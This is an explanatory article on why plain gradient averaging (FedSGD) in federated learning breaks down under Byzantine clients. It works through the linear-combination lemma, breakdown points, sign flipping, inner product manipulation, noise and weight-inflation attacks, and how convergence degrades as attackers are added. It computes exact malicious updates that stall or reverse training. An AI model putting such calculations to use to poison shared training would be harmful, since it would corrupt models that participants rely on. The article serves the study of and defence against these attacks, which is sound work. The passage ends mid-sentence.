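# Why plain gradient averaging (FedSGD) fails under Byzantine attack, and how convergence worsens as attackers are added

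## What are FedSGD and a Byzantine client?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants, called clients, keep to themselves. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client computes a correction to the model from its own data and sends only that correction to a central server, which combines what it receives into a new version of the model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google uses the method for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

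FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent) combines the corrections in the simplest way, by averaging one small correction from each client per round. It is hard to do better when every client is honest. But the average gives a false correction the same weight as a true one, so a single client can dictate the result by sending a suitably chosen false vector. A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, whether through malice or fault.

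### Loss, gradient and step

A neural network can be treated here as a long list of adjustable numbers, called its parameters and written w. A loss function L(w) measures how wrong the network's predictions are, averaged over the training examples. Training searches for a w that makes L(w) small.

The gradient ∇L(w) guides the search. It has one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The gradient therefore points uphill, and a training step goes the other way:

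w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η controls the length of the step. For a model with a single parameter w and the loss L(w) = w², the gradient at w = 3 is 6. With η = 0.1, the step moves w to 2.4 and lowers the loss from 9 to 5.76. If the gradient had the wrong sign, the step would move w to 3.6 and raise the loss to 12.96.

Computing the exact gradient means going through all the data, which is slow. Stochastic gradient descent instead uses a small random sample, called a mini-batch. The resulting gradient is noisy but correct on average.

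### One round of FedSGD

At round t the server broadcasts the current parameters w(t) to n clients. Client i draws a mini-batch from its own data, computes the gradient g_i of the loss on that batch, and sends g_i back. The server takes the arithmetic mean of the n gradients and makes one step:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(1/n)Σg_i

Then the next round begins. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) presents the algorithm in this form. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same loop and adds that if a client sends nothing, the server counts its gradient as zero.

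When all clients are honest and draw their data independently from the same source, averaging their gradients gives a much less noisy estimate of the true gradient than a single client would. The expected value of each g_i is the true gradient, so the mean is an unbiased estimate. Let σ² be the variance of one client's gradient, meaning its expected squared distance from the true gradient. Because the errors are independent, the sum of n gradients has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. With 100 clients, the typical error is a tenth of what a single client would give.

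McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) observed this effect in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. When they trained an image classifier with one client per round, its accuracy swung widely. Averaging over more clients smoothed out the swings.

The assumption that all clients' data come from a common source is called the IID (independent and identically distributed) assumption. Real clients usually violate it, since the messages on one person's phone are not a representative sample of everyone's. To imitate an extreme non-IID case, McMahan and colleagues sorted a set of handwritten digits by label, cut it into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so that most clients had examples of only two digits. Averaging is still justified in this case if the goal is to minimise the average of the clients' losses, because the gradient of an average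 is the average of the gradients. However, any one honest gradient may point far away from the mean, so an honest client with unusual data can look much like a dishonest one.

### FedSGD and FedAvg

Both names come from McMahan and colleagues, whose FedSGD differs slightly from the version above. Their server picks a random fraction of the clients in each round, each chosen client computes the gradient over all its local data, and the server weights each gradient by the client's share of the examples. Most work on Byzantine clients instead uses one mini-batch per client and equal weights. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) adopts equal weights to restrict the power of Byzantine clients. With equal weights, a client cannot gain influence by overstating how much data it has.

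FedSGD gives the same result if each client takes the step w(t) − ηg_i itself and sends the resulting model, and the server averages the models. In FedAvg, or federated averaging, each client can take many such steps on its own data before it replies, which can greatly reduce communication. On the digit task with IID data, a convolutional network needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy, but 18 rounds of FedAvg when each client made 20 passes over its data per round. With the two-digit clients, FedSGD needed 483 rounds and FedAvg needed 173.

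A FedSGD client sends a gradient, while a FedAvg client sends the result of several steps of local training. The distinction is easily lost because many authors also use "FedAvg" to mean that the server takes a plain mean instead of applying a more defensive rule. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024), for example, uses "the standard FedAvg approach" as the undefended baseline in a comparison of defences. When a paper reports that "FedAvg" collapsed under attack, the result is about FedSGD if the clients took only one local step.

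### Byzantine clients

The word "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where it describes components that fail by sending wrong or contradictory messages instead of stopping. Pease, Shostak and Lamport first posed the problem of reaching agreement despite such failures in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the name with a story about generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the algorithm, while traitors "may do anything they wish".

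One requirement in that work that is relevant to FedSGD is that a small number of traitors must not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues meet it by combining the generals' opinions with a robust method such as a majority vote, whereas FedSGD takes the mean of its clients' gradients. The paper's best-known result, that agreement by oral messages requires more than two-thirds of the generals to be loyal, does not carry over directly, because it concerns traitors who tell different generals different things, and a FedSGD client reports to one trusted server.

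A Byzantine client need not be malicious. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the published version of the paper by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local datasets among the causes. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) adds noisy labels and faults in the code that prepares the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a deliberate attempt to spoil the model and an arbitrary malfunction look the same to the server. A deliberate attack can do more damage, however, because the attacker can choose the worst possible vector.

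### What an attacker knows, alters and wants

Theorists usually assume a very powerful attacker. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, Byzantine clients know the server's aggregation rule (the function that combines the clients' updates into one), see every honest gradient before choosing their own, and can act together. A guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against any weaker one. A real attacker more likely sees only the data on the devices it controls and the model that the server broadcasts.

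A client that knows η and n can still calculate the sum of the other clients' gradients from the round just finished. It uses the difference between w(t) and w(t+1) to recover the sum of all the gradients, then subtracts its own. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey, describes this subtraction as a way to estimate the other clients' contribution with high accuracy. If clients use fresh mini-batches in each round, the result is only an estimate of what they will send next.

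Attackers also differ in what they can alter. In data poisoning, the attacker changes a client's training data, and the client's software then correctly computes a gradient on the altered data. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and writes the update directly. Model poisoning is much more powerful because there may be no dataset that would produce the vector the attacker wants. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y). Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data will make it 50, but an attacker who writes the update can send 50.

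(Terms vary here as well. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) reserves "Byzantine" for clients that can also tamper with the protocol for adding up the updates, and uses "update poisoning" for the power to send a false one. The wider sense is the usual one in work on gradient averaging.)

Four attacks recur in the experiments. Li and colleagues describe all of them.

| Attack | What the Byzantine client sends under FedSGD | What it has to know |
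|---|---|---|
| Noise | Its gradient plus random numbers | Its own gradient |
| Sign flipping | The negative of its own gradient | Its own gradient |
| Label flipping | An honestly computed gradient on data with changed labels (with ten digits, each 2 becomes a 7) | Its own data |
| Inner product manipulation (IPM) | −ε times the average honest gradient | The average honest gradient |

All four aim to make the model worse on everything or to keep it from ever finishing training, which the literature calls untargeted poisoning. Other attackers want the model to work normally except on particular inputs, such as cars against a striped background. These targeted and backdoor attacks are a separate problem, since a model can carry a backdoor while its training looks normal. Untargeted damage can also escape notice if it is small. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model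 reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

### Notation and the two meanings of "attack intensity"

In each round, the server averages updates from n clients. Of these, f are Byzantine, so the attacker share is β = f/n. The attack strength ε is the size of a malicious update divided by the size of the average of the honest updates.

When the server samples its clients, β varies from round to round. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server picks 10 at random each round. The average β is 0.1, but about a third of rounds contain no attacker and about 6% contain three or more. Li and colleagues had every client take part in every round because the defences they tested assume an honest majority, and an unlucky draw could break that assumption.

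Authors use the phrase "attack intensity" for both β and ε. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, define the "intensity level" as the malicious fraction of the clients selected in a round, which is β. Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *H+*, use the same phrase for the Byzantine clients' combined weight in the average, which equals β if all clients hold equal amounts of data. In *Federated Behavioural Planes*, however, greater attack intensity means that the same attackers add larger random noise to the model, and β denotes the size of that noise.

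Raising ε makes the false updates in the average larger without changing the honest ones. Raising f while n stays fixed replaces honest updates with false ones.

### Reading a convergence curve

Most of the experimental evidence comes as curves that plot either loss or test accuracy against the number of training rounds. Loss should fall, and test accuracy, which is measured on examples the model has not trained on, should rise. When training goes well, accuracy climbs steeply at first and then levels off.

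An attack can affect the training curve in several ways. If it only slows training, the curve reaches the usual level later. If it biases training, the curve flattens early at an error floor, a level of loss that further training cannot reduce. If it reverses training, the loss rises and accuracy falls towards that of guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common classes. A jagged curve is a sign of noisy updates. Slow training and an error floor are easy to confuse in a short experiment, because a slow run that stops at round 200 looks just like one that has hit a floor.

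A flat curve does not by itself indicate an attack. In one of McMahan and colleagues' runs without attackers, FedSGD reached 99.22% accuracy after 1,200 rounds and had not improved by round 6,000. The useful comparison is with a run that has no attackers but is otherwise identical, including the learning rate, because the learning rate alone can change the slope.

Summarizing a training run with a single number can hide a loss of accuracy under attack. McMahan and colleagues count the rounds until accuracy first reaches a target, after replacing each point on the curve with the best accuracy up to that round. Zuo and colleagues report the maximum test accuracy. Both are reasonable ways to compare methods that stay accurate once trained, but a run that climbs to 70% and then falls to 10% under attack has the same maximum as one that stays at 70%.

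## How can one malicious client control the average?

A FedSGD client that knows what the others are sending can set the average to any value by choosing its own vector.

### The linear-combination lemma

Blanchard and colleagues proved this in 2017 for a wider class of rules than the mean. Suppose the server's output is a linear combination of the clients' vectors,

F = Σλ_i g_i

where the weights λ_i are constants and none of them is zero. Then for any vector U, a single Byzantine client can make F equal to U.

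To prove it, one only has to write down the vector that the client sends. Let client n be Byzantine, and let H be the sum of the terms λ_i g_i from all the other clients. Client n sends

g_n = (U − H)/λ_n

The server multiplies this by λ_n, which gives U − H, and adds it to H. The result is U.

The −H in this formula cancels the honest clients' contributions, leaving only U. Dividing by λ_n compensates for the weight the server will apply, and is the only step that requires λ_n to be non-zero. A server could defeat the attack by giving the attacker a weight of zero, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, it would first have to identify the attacker.

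In plain averaging every weight is 1/n, so to make the average equal U, the attacker sends nU minus the sum of the other clients' vectors. Suppose there are ten clients, each sending a single number, and the nine honest ones send 1. The attacker wants an average of −1, so that the model moves at its normal speed in the wrong direction. It has to send 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The ten numbers then add up to −10, and their average is −1. To stop the model, the attacker only needs to send −9, which makes the average zero and leaves the parameters unchanged.

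| Clients | False value that stops training | False value that reverses it at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9 | −19 |
| 100 | −99 | −199 |
| 1,000 | −999 | −1,999 |

Adding honest clients dilutes the false value, but the attacker can compensate by sending a larger one. The required size grows in proportion to n, and with 1,000 clients it is still far below the largest number the usual 32-bit format can store, about 3 × 10³⁸. The false update stands out more in a larger federation, but plain averaging includes no check for outliers.

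The attacker can also choose the next model. The server computes w(t+1) = w(t) − ηF, so an attacker who wants the next model to be v must make the average F equal (w(t) − v)/η. In the example with the one-parameter loss L(w) = w², let w = 3 and η = 0.1, so nine honest clients send the correct gradient, 6. To move the parameter to 100 in one round, the tenth client must make the average −970, so it sends −9,754.

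The weakness also exists outside federated learning. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li note in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* that ordinary mini-batch training across several machines is vulnerable to a single Byzantine failure.

### Exact steering and mere disruption

To hit U exactly, the attacker has to know H, as it does in the model of Blanchard and colleagues. A real client usually has to guess the sum of the other updates, and the average misses U by the error in that guess divided by n. In the example with ten clients, if the honest ones each send 1.2 when the attacker expected 1, its update of −19 produces an average of −0.82, which still reverses training.

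When the data are IID, an attacker can get a similar result without seeing any other update. It computes its own honest gradient and multiplies it by −(2n − 1). Every honest gradient equals the true gradient in expectation, so the expected average is the true gradient with its sign reversed. The average is noisy because the attacker has magnified the error from one mini-batch. With many clients, its variance is about 4σ², so the typical error is about twice that of a single client's gradient. The attacker can reduce this error by using a larger batch. But if its data differ a lot from everyone else's, its own gradient may be a poor estimate of the average.

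An attacker who only wants to spoil the model needs even less, because any sufficiently long vector will swamp the honest ones, whatever its direction. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) found that plain averaging failed against both kinds of attacker on handwritten digits, with 6 Byzantine clients out of 20. Their "omniscient" attacker knew all the correct gradients and sent the negative of their sum, multiplied by 10²⁰. Their "Gaussian" attacker knew nothing and sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 200.

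The Gaussian attack would have worked with fewer than six attackers. A single attacker would add noise with a standard deviation of 200/20 = 10 to every coordinate of the average. At the learning rate of 0.1 that Xie and colleagues used, this noise would move every parameter by about 1 in a random direction each round, which is a large change when most of the network's parameters are well below 1.

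A faulty client can do the same by accident. If a division by zero leaves NaN ("not a number") in its update, any sum that includes that value is also NaN, and so is the new model. A server can easily check for NaN, but it has to do so before averaging.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this kind of fragility with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to move an estimate arbitrarily far. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives Donoho and Huber's version for finite samples. For an estimate computed from n values, the breakdown point is k/n, where k is the smallest number of values that someone could alter freely to change the estimate without limit.

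For the mean, k is 1, because changing one value by D changes the mean by D/n, and D can be arbitrarily large. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, as Li and colleagues report for both FedSGD and FedAvg.

The median is the middle value after sorting, or halfway between the two middle values if n is even. Its breakdown point is about 1/2. As long as more than half of the values are honest, an attacker can move the median within the range of the honest values but not outside it. If the median were above every honest value, more than half of the values would be below it, which is impossible. The same argument shows that it cannot be below every honest value.

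*FedRAD* (2021), a paper about a defence for federated learning, illustrates the difference with ten hypothetical outputs from ten clients' models.

| Values | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 15 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 1005 | 103 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 1004, 1004, 1005, 1005 | 403 | 3 |

If a fifth client also adds 1,000 to its value, changing one of the 3s to 1003, half of the values are false. The median jumps to 503, so it has broken down as well.

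Some papers give the mean's breakdown point as 0 because they use a different convention. *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2023) gives this value and explains that a single malicious sample can do unlimited harm. A set of MIT lecture notes, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), defines the breakdown point as the largest share of bad data that an estimate can withstand, which is zero for the mean. The notes also prove that the breakdown point cannot exceed one half for any estimate that shifts along with the data, meaning that adding 5 to every value adds 5 to the estimate. If an attacker moves half of the values far away, such an estimate cannot distinguish the genuine half from the moved half.

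### Weighting clients by the size of their data

The lemma allows any non-zero weights, so it also covers the original FedSGD, which weights each client by its share of the training examples. The size of the false update then depends on the attacker's weight. If the honest clients all send 1 and the attacker has weight p, it must send 1 − 2/p to make the average −1. For p = 0.1 this gives −19, as before.

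Shares can be very uneven. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) studies skin images from six medical centres. The largest centre holds 53.4% of the training images and the smallest holds 1.9%. By the formula above, the smallest centre would have to send about −104, and the largest only −2.7. With equal weights, either would have to send −11. The largest centre could reverse training just by flipping the sign of its update, because the average would then be 0.466 − 0.534, which is slightly below zero.

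These figures assume that the server knows the true dataset sizes. Usually it has to rely on the sizes that clients report, because inspecting the data would defeat the purpose of federated learning. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that any malicious client can therefore claim a larger dataset to gain a higher weight. *Federated Learning* (2021), a signal-processing overview, observes that a false claim also changes how the server treats honest clients, whose vectors arrive intact but count for less.

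Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested how much influence one client could gain this way. In one of their two tasks, they divided 60,000 images of digits among 100 clients and let a single attacker declare 10 million examples, which gives it at least 99.4% of the weight. To turn an average of 1 into −1, the attacker would need to send only about −1.01, whereas with equal weights it would have to send −199. The attacker can therefore exaggerate its dataset size instead of its update, and the update itself no longer looks unusual.

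The attackers in these experiments used simple methods, either label flipping or returning the negative of the server's current model. Portnoy and colleagues ran each attack with a single client that declared 10 million examples, and again with 10% of the clients declaring a million each. When the server used the declared sizes unchanged, accuracy fell quickly even with one attacker, both with the plain mean and with two robust rules, the median and the trimmed mean (which drops the most extreme values in each coordinate before averaging). According to the 2022 journal version of the paper, the robust rules eventually did worse than random guessing. Both rules rely on honest clients holding most of the weight, and after one false declaration they no longer did.

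The server could ignore the declared sizes and use equal weights, as Cambus and colleagues do, but when clients' datasets were very unequal, this lowered accuracy in Portnoy and colleagues' runs without attackers, most of all for the median. They propose capping the declared sizes so that the largest 10% of clients can never hold more than half of the total weight. With the cap, the median and the trimmed mean stayed stable when 10% of clients were malicious, but the plain mean reached a lower accuracy, and it occasionally dropped suddenly even with a single attacker. A cap lowers λ_n but does not make it zero, so the lemma still holds. On the digit task, the plain mean under attack usually did better with equal weights than with capped ones, since the cap still lets attackers hold almost half of the weight.

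### One false value in each coordinate

So far, one client has sent a false vector and the others true ones. Xie and colleagues drop the assumption that all the false values come from the same client. They treat a round as a table with a row for each client and a column for each parameter. False values can appear anywhere in the table, and only the number in each column matters.

One false entry per column is enough to control a plain average. Let g_j be the true gradient for parameter j. In column j, the attacker replaces one entry with −g_j minus the sum of the other n − 1 entries. The column then adds up to −g_j, so its average is −g_j/n. If this happens in every column, the server's average is −g/n, which points directly opposite the true gradient. With nine honest values of 1, the false value is −10 and the average is −0.1. The model moves backwards at a tenth of the normal speed, and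 a more negative false value would move it backwards faster.

In their proof, Xie and colleagues put all the false values in one client's row, which is a special case of the lemma. But the server averages each column separately, so the mean is the same whichever row a false value is in. With 20 clients and 1,000 parameters, each client could supply 50 of the 1,000 false values. Only 5% of the numbers would be false, yet every client would count as Byzantine. A network fault could produce this pattern even if all the clients were honest. This pattern also defeats rules such as Krum that select one client's vector, because every vector may contain a false entry.

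Xie and colleagues tested this case on a digit-recognition network by flipping four bits in one of the 20 clients' values for each of the first 1,000 gradient coordinates. In the usual 32-bit format, these bits include the sign and the two highest bits of the exponent. Flipping them reverses the sign of a typical gradient entry, which is smaller than 1, and makes it about 2⁶⁴ times too large. Plain averaging and four of the other six rules tested failed under this attack. The two that withstood it both use the median of each coordinate.

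Another test used far fewer false values. Twenty servers each held an equal share of the parameters, and an attacker at one server multiplied each incoming number by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Only the same two rules withstood this attack.

### If the server rejects enormous updates

The lemma's proof works only if the attacker can send a vector of any length. A −19 among nine 1s is easy to spot, and a server could discard every update longer than some limit C. Its output would then no longer be a linear combination with constant weights, because an update's weight would drop to zero if it were longer than C.

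With a limit of 2 in the ten-client example, the most damaging value the attacker can send is −2. The average falls from 1 to 0.7, so training slows but still moves in the right direction. With 1,000 clients, the average would be 0.997. Adding honest clients helps here because the limit stops the attacker from scaling up its update to match.

If a server averages vectors no longer than C, the average is also no longer than C, so strictly speaking the server has no breakdown point below 1. Davies and Gather point out that the same is true of any estimate with a fixed bound. But the breakdown point measures only how far an estimate can move, and a short step in the wrong direction still raises the loss.

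A single client can sometimes cause such a step while staying within the limit. Suppose that five of the nine honest clients send 1 and the other four send −0.8, because their data differ or their mini-batches are noisy. Their values add to 1.8, so an attacker who sends −2 makes the average negative. The honest values are likely to cancel out like this late in training, when the true gradient is close to zero but the noise in each client's gradient is not.

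Some attacks use updates small enough to pass any reasonable size limit. Malkani, for example, tests inner product manipulation with ε = 0.5, which makes the false update half as long as the average honest one. One such client among ten equally weighted clients only slows training, so an attacker who relies on updates of ordinary size generally needs more clients. A client that can lie about the size of its dataset doesn't need the extra clients, because a value of −1.01 was enough in Portnoy and colleagues' setting and would pass a limit of 2.

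## How should convergence change as attackers are added?

When attackers can send only updates of limited size, the damage depends on the number of attackers. Inner product manipulation (IPM) is the easiest case to work out, because the server's average is always a multiple of the honest clients' average.

### The factor c

Let ḡ be the average of the n − f honest gradients in one round, and let each of the f attackers send −εḡ. The honest gradients add up to (n − f)ḡ and the false ones to −fεḡ. Dividing the total by n gives the server's average:

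cḡ, where c = 1 − β(1 + ε)

Li and colleagues give the same formula in different notation. Each additional attacker lowers c by (1 + ε)/n. The 1 comes from losing an honest gradient, and the ε from the false one that replaces it.

The sign of c decides whether training makes progress. A small step changes the loss by about −η times the inner product of the true gradient and the server's average. (The inner product is positive if two vectors point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite ones.) Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) built the attack on this fact in *Fall of Empires*, and argue that keeping the server's output within some distance of the true gradient is not enough to protect training, because the true gradient becomes so short near the end that a nearby vector can point the opposite way.

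If ḡ is close to the true gradient, the inner product is about c times the gradient's squared length. The loss therefore falls while c is positive, but more slowly than without attackers. At c = 0 the model stops changing, and when c is negative each step increases the loss.

Setting c to zero gives the attack strength that stops training, ε = n/f − 1. For a single attacker this is n − 1, which matches the −9 that stopped the model in the example with ten clients. Equivalently, the share of attackers needed to stop training at a given strength is β = 1/(1 + ε). Attackers whose updates are the same length as the honest average (ε = 1) need half of the clients. At ε = 0.5 they need two-thirds, and at ε = 100 about 1%. Li and colleagues tested these last two strengths. The weaker attack can only slow plain averaging down when most clients are honest, because stopping it takes two-thirds of the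 clients.

### What a smaller c costs in rounds

The loss F(w) = w²/2 has its minimum at w = 0, and its gradient is w. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and no noise, each round multiplies w by 1 − 0.1c. Reducing w tenfold takes ln 10 / −ln(1 − 0.1c) rounds, which is about 22 rounds at c = 1, 45 at c = 0.5 and 229 at c = 0.1.

The table applies this to ten clients. Its last two columns assume ε = 1. The figures are calculated from the formulas above, not measured.

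| Attackers out of 10 | ε that stops training | c at ε = 1 | Rounds to make w ten times smaller at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 22 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.8 | 28 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 37 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.4 | 56 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 114 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | never |

Each attacker lowers c by the same amount, but the number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/c, so later attackers add far more rounds. The first adds about 6 and the fourth about 58. With six attackers, c is −0.2, and w grows tenfold in about 116 rounds.

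As long as c is positive, the server could cancel this attack by raising its learning rate from η to η/c. Its steps would then be the same as if only the n − f honest clients had taken part. The server doesn't know c, but anyone who tunes the learning rate by trial and error might find the right value without noticing the attack. Weak IPM also leaves no permanent error, because the false updates shrink along with the honest gradient and vanish at the minimum. The slowdown still matters when the number of rounds is fixed. With three attackers, the first tenfold reduction would take nearly all of a planned 60 rounds.

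### Why sign flipping is worse than it looks

A sign-flipping client reverses its own gradient. If the data are IID, it is equivalent on average to an IPM attacker with ε = 1. Every client's gradient then has the same expected value g, the true gradient, so the expected average is (1 − β)g − βg = (1 − 2β)g, which is cg for ε = 1.

The two attacks affect the noise differently. This calculation uses only their definitions and does not come from a published paper. Sign flipping weakens the signal but not the noise, because reversing the sign of a random vector doesn't change its variance. The variance of the average is therefore still σ²/n, as it would be without attackers. IPM attackers send a reversed copy of the honest average, including its noise, so the signal and the noise shrink together.

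The signal-to-noise ratio here is the squared length of the expected average divided by the average's variance. Sign flipping multiplies this ratio by (1 − 2β)². The variance of a mini-batch gradient is inversely proportional to batch size, so every client needs a batch 1/(1 − 2β)² times as large to restore the ratio. IPM lowers the ratio only because f clients no longer contribute data, and a batch 1/(1 − β) times as large makes up for that.

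| Share of attackers | Batch needed under sign flipping | Batch needed under IPM |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 1.25 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 1.7 times |

The two attacks also differ in their effect at the end of training. With noisy gradients and a constant learning rate, w keeps jittering around 0. In the example with F(w) = w²/2 and η = 0.1, if 40% of clients are attackers, c = 0.2 under either attack. Under sign flipping, the long-run variance of w is about 4.8 times its value without attackers. Under IPM, it is about a third of that attack-free value, because IPM acts like a cut in the learning rate. Sign flipping does not act this way, so a server that raises its learning rate to offset it regains speed but also amplifies the noise.

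A factor of the same form as 1/(1 − 2β)² appears in a published result for a different aggregation rule. In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had each client send only the sign of each gradient entry, and the server took a majority vote for each entry. They proved a convergence bound when a share α of clients, below one half, invert their gradients. The attackers multiply the noise term in the bound by 1/(1 − 2α). Since this term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clients, offsetting the attack takes 1/(1 − 2α)² times as many clients. The proof assumes that the noise in each entry is symmetric with a single peak, which the calculation for plain averaging does not need.

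If the data are not IID, sign flipping can also make the model converge to the wrong point. Suppose the honest clients' gradient is w, as before, but w = u fits the attackers' data best, so their gradient is w − u. After they flip the sign, the average is (1 − 2β)w + βu, which is zero at w = −βu/(1 − 2β). The model converges to −u/3 with 20% attackers and to −2u with 40%, both on the opposite side of the honest optimum from u.

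### When honest gradients are long and their average is short

An attack with ε = 3 sounds conspicuous, but ε compares a false update with the honest average, and the average can be much shorter than a typical honest gradient. One client's gradient has an expected squared length of ‖g‖² + σ², where ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient. If the noise σ is three times ‖g‖, a typical honest gradient is about 3.2 times as long as the true one. Attackers who know g can send vectors of that length in the opposite direction without standing out by size. Their strength is then about 3.2, and the share needed to stop training falls from 50% to 24%. If σ is ten times ‖g‖, they need only 9%. (This estimate ignores the noise that remains in the honest average.)

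Noise of this relative size is common in practice. Bernstein and colleagues measured it while training ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs with batches of 128. From about the fortieth pass over the data onward, every entry of the gradient was smaller than 1.15 times its noise. Other things being equal, a fixed group of attackers becomes more dangerous as training goes on, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise does not.

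Noise weakens majority voting in a similar way. In *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025) proved that, even when attackers know the true gradient and collude, training converges if their share stays below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that an honest client gets the sign of a gradient entry right. If honest clients are always right, this limit is one half. When an entry is as large as its noise, the paper's bound guarantees that p is at least 0.72, which gives a limit of about 31%. When the entry is a tenth of its noise, the guaranteed p falls to about 0.525 and the limit to below 5%.

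### A constant push leaves a permanent error

So far the false updates have been proportional to gradients, so they fade as training approaches the minimum. An attacker can instead send the same vector a in every round. For F(w) = w²/2 without noise, the average is then (1 − β)w + βa. Training stops where this is zero:

w = −aβ/(1 − β)

This result also follows from the definitions. It does not depend on the learning rate, so lowering the rate only makes the model take longer to reach the same wrong point. The table gives that point's distance from the true minimum and the loss remaining at that point, for a = 1.

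| Share of attackers | Distance from the minimum | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.092 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.222 |

The remaining loss is an error floor that grows with the square of the distance, so four times as many attackers produce 36 times the loss. Doubling the length of *a* quadruples the loss. Unlike weak IPM, a constant push does permanent damage at any share of attackers, although the damage is slight when the share is small. With 1% attackers, the remaining loss is about 0.00005.

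The training curve would look normal at first. While w is far from the minimum, the honest gradients are much longer than a, and training runs at nearly 1 − β times its speed without attackers. The curve flattens only when the honest gradients have shrunk enough for the attackers to balance them.

The same calculation applies when the server discards every update longer than a limit C. An attacker then does the most damage in any round by sending a vector of length C directly against the true gradient. The average points the wrong way whenever the honest gradient is shorter than Cβ/(1 − β), so one attacker among ten clients with a limit of 2 can stop the gradient from shrinking below about 0.22. In the one-parameter example, a client that always sends the constant C does exactly as much damage as one that knows the true gradient.

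The ratio β/(1 − β), which equals f/(n − f), also limits robust aggregation rules. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) divides the distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the largest distance between any two honest updates. It reports that, with f attackers, no rule can guarantee a ratio below f/(n − f). For example, suppose n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. The clients sending 0 could be all the honest ones, in which case the honest clients agree exactly and the rule has to output 0. But the clients sending 1 could equally be honest, with f of the zeros coming from attackers, and the honest average would then be f/(n − f). The unavoidable error of a robust rule is therefore proportional to how much the honest clients disagree, while the error of plain averaging is proportional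 to the length of the updates the attackers choose to send.

### Random noise adds variance but no bias

If a client adds random noise to its gradient, and the noise has zero mean and is independent from round to round, the server's average becomes more variable but its expected value is still the true gradient. If f clients each add noise of variance τ², the variance of the average rises from σ²/n to (σ² + βτ²)/n. *Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent Using Sequential Semidefinite Programs* (2017) covers zero-mean noise in a remark. Because the noise adds no bias, the model behaves much as it does in ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

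With a constant learning rate, the noise keeps the loss above its minimum by an amount proportional to the learning rate. *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), a retrospective on a standard tool for proving convergence, gives this result and also reports that with a suitably decreasing learning rate, the error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The server can therefore reach a lower loss by using a smaller learning rate and training longer. Suppose 10% of clients add noise with a standard deviation ten times that of an honest gradient. The variance of the average is then 11 times as large, so the server needs a learning rate about 11 times smaller to reach the same loss, and training takes about 11 times as long.

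Some published noise attacks have a nonzero mean. Li and colleagues drew their noise from a distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1. The mean adds a constant push of 0.1 to every parameter, and lowering the learning rate can't remove the resulting error. In a network with a million parameters, this push has norm 100 before the server multiplies it by β. An experiment with such noise therefore tests the effects of bias and variance together.

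### A published bound for biased gradients

The examples so far have used a one-parameter loss. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, proved a general result for training in which each gradient contains a systematic error (bias) as well as random noise. They had compressed and approximate gradients in mind, not attackers, but their theorem applies to any bias that satisfies its assumptions. There are four of these:

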